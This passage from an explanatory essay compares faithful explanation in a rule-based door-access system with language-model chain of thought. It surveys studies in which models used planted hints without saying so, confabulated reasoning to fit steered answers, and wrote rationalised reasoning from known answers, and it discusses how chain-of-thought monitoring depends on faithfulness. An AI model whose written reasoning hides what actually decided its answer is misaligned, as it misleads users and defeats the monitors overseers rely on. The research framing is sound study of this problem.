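Reordering is harmless when the explanation is just a list of reasons, since "trained and not suspended" means the same as "not suspended and trained". It can mislead when readers take the order as a description of the search. The system checks for a suspension only after it has established that a visitor is trained. If we told the guard that the system checks for suspensions first, and Ben was then refused for lack of training, the guard would conclude that Ben has no suspension on record, although the system had not checked for one.

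Merging steps is safe if it leaves out nothing important. We can shorten "she passed the course, and anyone who passed is trained" to "she is trained" for a guard who knows what training means. But shortening "we looked for a suspension and found none" to "she is not suspended" states as fact something inferred only from the lack of a record.

The Security Assistant merges information more drastically. In its rules, prevention connects five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that cancels the defence. The explanation includes only the defence and the damage it prevents. This is much easier to read, but if damage that would cancel the defence is likely, the explanation omits what the reader most needs to know. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* accepts a coarser explanation if it preserves the structure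 relevant to the decision and makes clear that it is an approximation. The Security Assistant's explanation doesn't make that clear.

Adding a definition rarely makes an explanation less faithful. Moore and Paris describe a system that advises programmers on their code. It recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF because SETF works on any "generalized variable". The system's record of what the user knows doesn't include that term, so the system adds a definition. The definition wasn't a reason for the recommendation, and readers are unlikely to think it was.

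Adding a reason is riskier. "Ana may enter because she passed the course and has an escort" contains two true statements, but it suggests that the system checked both and perhaps that she needs both. An easy fix is to write, "The system let her in because she passed the course and has no suspension on record. She also has an escort, which would have been enough." This version contains more than the trace, but readers can tell which part describes the system's reasoning.

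### Three tests

One way to test an explanation is to match every statement in it to the trace. The explanation that Ana passed the course and is not suspended meets this test, but the escort explanation fails because the escort appears nowhere in the trace.

A statement can match a line of the trace and still be false as an explanation. If Ana is suspended but gets in with her escort, the trace still includes the proof that she is trained, yet "She may enter because she is trained" is false. Reasons for a conclusion have to match the derivation, and statements about the search have to match the rest of the trace. Even then, checking for these matches doesn't reveal what the explanation leaves out.

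A second test is to rebuild the conclusion from the explanation alone. We delete every fact that the explanation doesn't mention, run the rules again, and check whether the door still opens. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a graded version for neural networks, called sufficiency, which measures how the output changes when the model is given only the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important. In a related test, people try to predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation.

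The escort explanation passes the rebuilding test because an escort is enough to get in. The test checks only whether the reasons could support the conclusion, so an explanation can pass even if the system didn't use those reasons.

In systems that use negation as failure, an explanation can also pass the test while giving the wrong reason. Suppose we explain why the door opened for Ana, who is suspended, by saying "because she passed the course". When we delete the facts that this explanation doesn't mention, we also delete her suspension. The system then derives that she is trained and not suspended, and the door opens by a route that failed in the real run.

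The third test is to change a fact that the explanation cites and run the system again. If the fact mattered, the answer should change. For neural networks, researchers call this test erasure, and they use a measure called comprehensiveness to grade how much the output changes.

In Ana's original case, the system used the course record, but deleting it doesn't change the answer, because Rule 2 then lets her in. The test therefore wrongly indicates that the course didn't matter. Deleting the escort instead doesn't change the answer either, because Rule 1 still lets her in. So the test can't distinguish the fact the system used from the fact it ignored.

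| Explanation of Ana's entry | Match to the derivation | Rebuild from the cited facts | Delete the cited fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passed the course and is not suspended | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| She passed the course | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| She is escorted | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The problem is redundant support. Two facts are each sufficient to get Ana in, so deleting only one doesn't keep her out. Deleting both does, which shows that at least one of them matters but not which one the system used. The number of combinations to try also grows with the number of facts, and ten facts that could substitute for one another can be deleted in 1,023 combinations.

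We can fix the test by comparing traces as well as answers. Deleting the escort leaves the trace unchanged, while deleting the course record changes it at step 3, where the system looks for that record. But anyone who has the traces can use the matching test instead. People are most tempted to test answers alone when a system has no readable trace, and redundant support is hard to notice in such a system.

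Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use, without endorsing them. None of the three holds for the laboratory door.

- **Two systems make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way.** If we list the escort rule first, the door still gives every visitor the same answer, but it admits Ana because of her escort and not because of the course.
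- **On similar inputs, a system makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.** Deleting one record leaves Ana's result unchanged and changes the reasoning.
- **Different parts of the input contribute independently.** Ana's course record affects the answer only if she has no escort.

The first assumption implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for systems that always agree. By that standard, a method that correctly reported what each version of the door did would be unfaithful, while one that always cited the escort could count as faithful.

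Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the reasoning, so they expect any method to be wrong for some inputs, and they want researchers to measure how often and where. We can measure this for a program that cites the escort whenever there is one. Visitors can differ in whether they passed the course, are suspended, and have an escort, and five of the eight combinations open the door. The program is right about four of the five and wrong only about visitors who passed the course, have an escort and are not suspended. Ana is one of these visitors, and if most visitors are like her, the program will be wrong most of the time.

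### Why working backwards is not rationalising

Like a person rationalising a decision, a system that reasons backwards starts with a claim and then looks for support, but it accepts the claim only if it finds that support. The search for "Ben may enter" started in the same way as the search for "Ana may enter", but it failed, and the door stayed shut. A rationaliser who wanted Ben to get in would have kept the conclusion and looked for another reason, or invented one.

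This difference appears when we take away the course record and the escort. The backward search then drops its supposition, while the rationaliser still aims to open the door. With those facts in place, we can't tell the two processes apart, because both let Ana in and give a reason.

The second program, which explained Ana's entry by her escort, is harder to classify. Its search could also have failed in principle. But the door had already derived the conclusion correctly from the same rules and facts, so a thorough search was bound to find some proof. Finding one confirms that the conclusion follows from the knowledge base, but gives no evidence of how the door reached it. RIETO's searches are more informative because they can report that the plan has no justification. Even then, the plan stays the same until a person changes it.

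A backward search can still be one-sided. It stops at the first support it finds and looks for objections only where a rule requires it, so a suspended visitor with an escort gets in. Even then, the system's explanation isn't post hoc, because it would have refused the visitor without the escort.

People can also use a backward search to rationalise. Suppose a manager wants Ben in the laboratory. The search fails, so she adds the assumption that somebody will escort him and runs it again, and it succeeds. Each run was a proper search that could have failed, but the manager would not have accepted a failure. The derivation from the last run looks like any other, and only a record of both runs would show what she did.

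## Can a language model's chain of thought be read as a reasoning trace?

In a rule system, the conclusion comes only from the steps in the trace. The laboratory's system, for example, can't complete Rule 1 without looking up Ana's course record. A language model's chain of thought also sets out steps that lead to an answer, but the model may be able to reach the answer without them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the question and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers, computing numbers called activations. When the model writes the answer, its activations can depend on the written steps, on the question directly, or on both. So the model may have used the written steps to reach its answer, or it may have reached the answer another way.

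In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) survey evidence for and against reading a chain of thought as a reasoning trace. Parts of some models retrieve results from earlier steps and use them in later ones, so the text works as an external memory. But Dutta and colleagues found a model that also worked toward an answer directly from the question while it followed the written steps. On some tasks, models succeed after writing only a row of dots. Each extra token gives a model another pass through its layers, so writing can help the model without describing its computation.

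The survey also covers a small model that finds paths through trees by backward chaining, climbing one level of the tree in each layer. None of this search appears as text, so its trace is in the activations.

A model's own description of its work can be wrong too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying.

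### Planted cues and damaged reasoning

Most tests of chain of thought follow one of two designs from 2023. In one, Turpin and colleagues planted a cue in the prompt, such as ordering the answer options in its examples so that the correct one was always B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

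Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same but changed the model's chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the chain of thought much more in some tasks than in others.

The first design tests whether the text mentions something that influenced the answer, and the second tests whether the text itself influences the answer, so a text can pass either test and fail the other.

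### How often do models mention a hint they used?

Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions given to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought cited the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's activations in one such case. A trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. It had worked backwards from the hint by dividing 4 by 5 and writing down the result, 0.8, as the value of a cosine. The laboratory's system also works backwards from a claim, but it can't invent a fact it needs.

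*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general.

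Keyword searches found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. A keyword match also doesn't prove that the text admits any influence, because a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it already has.

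The rates also depend on the classification method. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a person suggests the answer, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. Chua and Evans, using their own version of the test, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test.

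The choice of hint matters even more. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest a wrong answer, on open-ended questions that the model gets right without help. If the model then switches to the suggested answer, the cause is unlikely to be a lucky guess or an ordinary mistake.

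### Answers that are present before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step", and averaged them separately for questions answered "yes" and questions answered "no". They then used the difference between the two averages as a direction to predict the answers to new questions.

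This table gives averages over the five models. A prediction score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two answers perfectly.

| Task | Prediction score before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judge whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judge whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
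| Decide whether a conclusion follows | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the reasoning barely improved accuracy and the answer was almost fully predictable in advance. Answers on the logic task were the least predictable, which fits the idea that models work out those answers as they write. Gemma 2 9B doesn't fit this pattern, because it gained the most from reasoning on the logic task, 24.2 points, yet its answers there were the easiest to predict.

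An answer can be predictable before the model has reached it. Anyone with the laboratory's records can predict that the door will open for Ana, but the system still has to search. Cox and colleagues therefore also replaced the reasoning with three dots to test whether the models needed it. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models mostly didn't need the text.

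*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next. On the anachronism task, the models did not need their reasoning, but wrong reasoning still constrained their answers. When researchers replaced the reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers.

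In the last experiment, the researchers steered the model by pushing its activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while it wrote. This changed answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, and the reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. In one example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the model gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

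Confabulation shows that a model can produce a coherent argument to fit a conclusion that came from elsewhere, but not how often this happens without steering. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. These models had up to 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. The researchers also tried one reasoning model, and had some success in predicting its answers but little in steering them.

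Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied reasoning without altering it. They took solutions by small Qwen3 models, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, a self-checking step did not change this rate. In a similar-looking step later, the model found a sign error, which raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, given only the text, were far from reliable at identifying the steps that mattered. Levy and colleagues found the same with human readers.

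Du and colleagues also found that when a model wrote longer reasoning, the share of responses in which it was likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That doesn't follow, because the model still wrote out its reasoning after every restart, and a high rate may only mean that it reasons reliably. If we restarted the laboratory's system 50 times from any step, it would reach the same answer every time, so by this measure no step would matter, even though the derivation needs several.

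### Can people label unfaithful reasoning?

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of over 1,000 chains of thought, and two experts labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful. Four models wrote the chains in response to questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
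| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the reasoning texts that led to right answers were unfaithful, compared with 52% of those that led to wrong answers. The more accurate model was sometimes less faithful. On a set of algebra questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% right and Llama 3.1-8B got 75.3%, but Qwen had a higher rate of unfaithful texts (26% against 22%).

The experts agreed closely after discussing difficult cases, and the project discarded the cases they couldn't settle. But they saw only the text, so their labels are better evidence of flaws in the writing than of what happened inside the model. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, which were the most common fault, and one-sided explanations. A skipped step may mean that the model did something it didn't write down, or that it reasoned badly and reported its reasoning accurately. A text with no visible fault may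 still have had nothing to do with the answer.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into separate features, which they treat as concepts. For each question, they compared the concepts active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. They then removed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

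Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other concepts had almost none. But the amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than cases overall to have an above-median effect. In a case study, some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

This is stronger evidence than a reader's impression, but it is about concepts, not sentences. The researchers used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. A concept that supports the answer in both cases may not have affected it through the written reasoning, even when the model produced some.

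### Reasoning written for a given answer

In all these experiments, researchers have to work out whether the answer came before the reasoning. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, they know it did, because they give a model a question and its answer and ask for the reasoning that connects them. Developers do this to make training data, since they often have good answers without written reasoning.

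Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* why training a model on reasoning written from a known answer can be harmful. The "student" model will have to reason without the answer, so it may learn to write confidently towards an answer it doesn't know.

They measure how strongly the answer shapes the reasoning in three ways.

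- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It ignores words that are already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- **Trajectory anchoring** measures how much easier the reasoning is to predict when the answer is visible. At each token, the researchers compare the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer, and then average the differences.
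- **Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much the reasoning gives the answer away.

Writing H for uncertainty (entropy), the second measure is

trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token without the answer) − H(next token with the answer)]

For the third, Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(A given Q and R) − ℓ(A given Q)] / −ℓ(A given Q)

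Suppose ℓ is −2 when the model has only the question and −0.5 when it also has the reasoning. The score is then 1.5/2 = 0.75, which means that the reasoning removed three quarters of the model's surprise at the answer. (Scores below 0 count as 0.)

Good reasoning can also score high on the third measure. Ana's derivation would score 1 because it makes "may enter" certain, as a good derivation should. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning helps to predict its conclusion, and treat only unusually high scores as suspicious. Trajectory anchoring is closer to what we mean by rationalising, because it measures how much the answer influences the steps as the model writes them.

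Peng and colleagues tested three remedies. The first tells the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and the second says so more forcefully. In the third, their own method, the model first writes a skeleton, which is a plan made of labelled steps such as "planning", "inference" or "backtrack". Each step has a short description that leaves out the results, so the model might write "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". It then writes the full reasoning from the plan. The model can see the answer throughout.

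The researchers used reference texts to set the scale for the scores below. The low end is reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer, and the high end is the answer itself, pasted in as if it were reasoning.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal it (forceful) | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
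| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but strengthened the answer's influence on each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and keep it in mind by monitoring for it. The analogy is plausible, but they measured the stronger influence, not the monitoring that is supposed to cause it.

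The skeleton lowered the three scores by 28%, 30% and 22%. Reasoning written without the answer tends to score low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring. The share of texts that did so rose from 38.0% to 54.8%, so almost half still did not.

Two language models also rated how much 500 texts seemed to depend on the answer, with lower scores being better. With the skeleton instruction alone, Claude Opus 4.6's average rating fell only slightly, from 3.56 to 3.45, and GPT-5.4's fell from 4.48 to 4.16. Training models to write and follow skeletons lowered the averages much more, to 2.70 and 3.04.

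The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on each kind of reasoning and tested it on subjects unlike those in the training questions, using competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.0 | 58.1 |
| Explain the answer | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 35.0 | 51.0 |
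| Skeleton | 40.0 | 53.2 |
| Skeleton, from a trained teacher | 44.2 | 56.6 |

Rationalised reasoning may explain part of the fall from 70.0 to 33.3, but so may the small amount of competition mathematics in the training questions. The differences between the trained versions are better evidence, and they favour the skeleton. But even the best version was far worse at competition mathematics than the model was before this training.

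Lower anchoring doesn't make the text a faithful explanation of the answer. One model, Qwen3-Max, produced the answers and other models wrote the reasoning, so the reasoning is post hoc whatever its anchoring score. A low score means the reasoning resembles what a model might write without knowing the answer, which is useful for training. The method also can't report that an answer can't be justified, whereas RIETO could do this for its lathe plans. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses almost the same procedure to produce post hoc reasoning deliberately, by giving a model the correct answer and asking for a convincing derivation.

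### Is an incomplete account an unfaithful one?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless somebody verifies it by other means. They say it should identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer, though it need not report every internal computation. The hint experiments suggest that chains of thought often don't meet this standard.

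Barez and colleagues worry about unfaithful chains of thought because people already rely on them. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and found that 217 had methods or safety claims that depended on the text being faithful. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did. They still recommend chains of thought for communicating with users and for monitoring models, since a monitor can catch bad intentions when the text mentions them.

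Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint tests wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. In their own version of the test, with three small models, at least 80% of the texts did not mention the hint that had changed the answer, but many of those texts passed other tests. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the reasoning with dots changed up to 60% of the answers, so those answers had depended on text that failed the hint test.

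Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. If the models leave out hints only to save space, they should mention the hints in some attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two models had a chance below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or marked with black squares, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. By their reasoning, those omissions look like real unfaithfulness.

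Even the result for the professor's opinion doesn't help someone who reads only one text. The effect of an omission depends on how the reader fills the gap, as it did for the guard who heard only that Ana had passed the course. If a derivation doesn't mention the professor, we would naturally expect the model to give the same answer without the professor's opinion, but the test includes only cases where the answer changed. A text can leave out routine arithmetic without harm, but readers form a false belief about the model when the text omits the factor that decided the answer.

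Zaman and Srivastava's strongest point is that a hint can affect a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Their analysis finds that the altered reasoning passes on part of the hint's effect, so the reasoning isn't always added after the answer is settled. But a biased argument can help lead the model to its answer and still leave out where the bias came from, in which case it isn't a faithful report of how the model reached that answer.

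Another objection is that we can learn little about ordinary use from planted hints. Du and colleagues point out that these tests examine only limited or unnatural situations. Barez and colleagues accept a similar problem with editing the reasoning. The model may never produce the edited text itself, so its answer may change because the text is strange. We therefore can't use the percentages from hint tests to determine how often everyday reasoning is unfaithful.

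Arcuschin and colleagues asked models ordinary questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, with no hint in the prompt. Models systematically favored "yes" or "no" and wrote reasoning to justify it. The researchers also found that some models made a mistake in one step and used the correct value later without mentioning the correction.

The objection is strongest for difficult problems, where a model may need to write down its intermediate results. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while responses to easier problems contained such a step less often. Barez and colleagues discuss this view and agree that it makes sense to judge faithfulness task by task.

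### Why the tests disagree

| Test | The text passes if | Why another test may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | It mentions the hint that changed the answer | The model may depend on the text without mentioning the hint |
| Replace the text with dots | The answer changes | The model may also know the answer without the text |
| Insert a mistake | The answer changes | The model may follow a text that it didn't need |
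| Make the model "unlearn" a step | Its direct answer changes | The model answers without writing any reasoning |
| Ask experts to read the text | They find no sign of unfaithfulness | A smooth text may have played no part in the answer |

Two tests of faithfulness, removing the reasoning and inserting a mistake into it, can give opposite results for the same model. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues' models would look unfaithful if we removed the reasoning and faithful if we inserted a mistake. In unlearning, researchers instead change the model itself so that it loses the knowledge stated in one step of its reasoning. If its direct answer then changes, that knowledge affected the answer, but the written sentence may not have.

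*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties: whether the chain of thought is enough to determine the answer, whether the answer also draws on the question directly, bypassing the text, and whether the answer needs the text. One of its measures of the third property was unreliable on its own. In the laboratory door example, we could settle a disagreement between measures by looking at the trace. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that there is no such standard for language models, so researchers can compare the measures with one another but can't check any of them against the reasoning itself.

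## Does reasoning through explicit arguments make a language model's explanations faithful?

Since a language model keeps no readable record of its reasoning, one approach is to have it supply pieces of the reasoning rather than the answer. These might be a rule that fits a goal or an argument against a claim. An ordinary program then combines them by a fixed procedure, so the program's part of the work has a readable trace, like the one in the laboratory door example.

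### Backward chaining with a language model

A classical backward-chaining program matches symbols, so somebody has to write its rules in a formal language. Suppose the laboratory's rules exist only in English. Under the rulebook, visitors who passed "the safety course" are trained, and the register lists Ana as having passed "the Tuesday induction". A classical program can't match these two names for the same course, but a language model probably can.

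In LAMBADA, the system with the goal "Eric is nice", an ordinary program keeps the list of goals and decides which to pursue next. It prompts a language model for four small jobs:

- check whether a known fact settles the goal;
- pick the rules whose conclusions match the goal;
- break a rule's conditions into new goals;
- check whether the rule's conclusion agrees with the goal or contradicts it.

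On logic problems written in English, LAMBADA was more accurate than chain of thought, especially when the proof needed many steps.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) built Entailer, which works without a supplied list of rules. A model writes premises from which the claim would follow, and the system then checks whether the model classifies each premise as true and whether the claim follows from them. It can repeat the process with a premise as the new claim. People judged that more than 70% of the resulting chains clearly showed how the answer followed from a set of facts.

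Entailer's designers call its chains "faithful", meaning that the answer follows from the chain. The rebuilding test uses the same standard, and the false explanation about Ana's escort also passed it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) object in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* that Entailer can't guarantee that the steps support the answer, because it relies on an opaque model to judge whether they do.

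Lee and Hwang (2024) give the model less to do in SymBa. A symbolic solver runs the whole search and calls the model only when the solver lacks a fact or rule for the current goal. The model then finds a relevant sentence and translates it into the solver's language. They argue that LAMBADA leaves out parts of the classical procedure, and report better results than earlier systems on seven sets of problems.

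| Step | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which goal comes next | Program | Solver |
| Find a rule for the goal | Model | Solver, or the model if the solver has none |
| Turn the rule's conditions into goals | Model | Solver |
| Judge whether a fact settles the goal | Model | Solver, after the model translates the fact |

In either system, the trace correctly shows which goals the program pursued and what the model returned for each. If the model accepts the Tuesday induction as the safety course, the trace records this, and the door opens because of it. But the trace doesn't show why the model accepted it. The model may have correctly identified the induction as that course, or it may accept anything with a similar name.

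### Arguments for and against a claim

Freedman and colleagues' argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, divide the work in a similar way for claims that can be argued for and against. One example is the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. A supporting argument is that milk is a traditional remedy, and an attacking argument is that no scientific study has confirmed that it works.

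An ArgLLM reaches a verdict in three steps.

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt lets it return "N/A" if it has no convincing argument.
2. A separate prompt asks the model how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The reply becomes the argument's base score.
3. A program computes the final strength of the claim from the scores. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5, and otherwise "false".

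In a deeper version, each of the two arguments also has one argument supporting it and another attacking it. Unlike Dung's argumentation frameworks, these structures let arguments support other arguments as well as attack them, and they give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it.

The formula in step 3 is called DF-QuAD. It first combines all the supporters of a claim into one number and all the attackers into another. For arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

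1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

or 0 if there are no arguments. For two arguments, this is the same as MYCIN's x + y(1 − x). Now let b be the claim's own base score, s the combined strength of its supporters, and a the combined strength of its attackers. The claim's final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least as large as a

b − b(a − s) if a is larger

Suppose a claim starts with a strength of 0.5 and has one supporting argument at 0.8 and one attacking argument at 0.4. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.4, so the claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the verdict is "true".

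A user who thinks the model underrated the attacker can raise its score to 0.9. The attacker is now ahead by 0.1, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the verdict becomes "false". A second user might then add an argument against the attacker and give it a score of 0.5. That cuts the attacker's strength to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The attacker is now behind by 0.35, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.675 and the verdict is "true" again.

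### How accurate are the verdicts?

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets cover common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. This table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the simpler version with two arguments. The model is GPT-4o mini except in the last row.

| Claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Model's confidence alone | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at model's confidence |
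|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Several steps | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical (GPT-4o) | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

They conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought. That is fair when the model first estimates how likely the claim is to be true and the program uses this estimate as the claim's base score. But in that setting, adding the arguments improved accuracy over the model's confidence alone by an average of only 0.3 percentage points across all 22 combinations of model and claims. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy was about 5 points lower than with the confidence alone.

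The gap was larger for a newer model and a different kind of question. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash records of debates and asked it questions such as which side had won. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, compared with 65.7% for an ArgLLM with a neutral start.

Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg, bases its arguments on what the speakers in the debate said and takes the claim's starting score from a second model. Qnt-Arg reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone, so the arguments added 1.4 points.

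In these experiments, DeepSeek was right 75.1% of the time when it received the same arguments, scores and starting score and gave the verdict itself. The formula was more accurate, and it also makes the last step readable.

### How much does the model's first answer decide?

A claim that starts with a high score can survive an argument against it that is much stronger than the argument for it. Suppose the model is 90% confident in a claim and then scores the supporter at 0.4 and the attacker at 0.8. The attacker leads by 0.4, so the claim's final strength is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the verdict is still "true" although the argument against has twice the score. To overturn a claim with a starting score b above 0.5, the attackers' lead must be at least 1 − 0.5/b, which is about 0.44 for b = 0.9.

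An explanation that shows only the arguments would therefore leave out what may be the main reason for the verdict. Freedman and colleagues use the example claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, those arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. It must have started at about 0.71, which was already high enough for a verdict of "true".

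Han and colleagues found that when the second model was at least 80% confident in its starting answer, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 wrong answers and introduced 33 new errors. They report that this lowered accuracy in the group by 0.63 percentage points, which implies about 1,270 cases, so more than 95% of the verdicts matched the starting answer. In some of those cases the arguments supported the starting answer anyway, but the arguments probably matter mostly when the starting score is close to 0.5.

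Giving the claim a neutral starting score removes that score's influence, but the model's opinion can still affect the verdict through the arguments. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called ITA, in which the model may write any number of arguments on each side. The claim always starts with a score of 0.5, and the verdict is "true", "false" or "uncertain". On 750 claims split equally among the three, an untrained model that wrote and scored the arguments was right 58.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced every argument's score with 0.5, it was still right 55.5% of the time.

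With equal scores, only the number of arguments on each side can affect the verdict. Three supporters and one attacker give a strength of 0.69, which counts as "true" because it is above two thirds. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the numbers of arguments alone carry a lot of information about the answer. The model may have produced three reasons for and one against because it already leaned toward "true" when it started writing, but a reader may take them as a fair survey of the evidence.

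There is also some evidence that scores don't simply echo what a model believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), four models argued both for and against their own prior beliefs, and a language model compared the arguments. It tended to rate arguments *against* the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The judge was assessing debates, so this doesn't tell us how a model scores its own arguments in an ArgLLM, which nobody seems to have measured directly.

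### What users can contest

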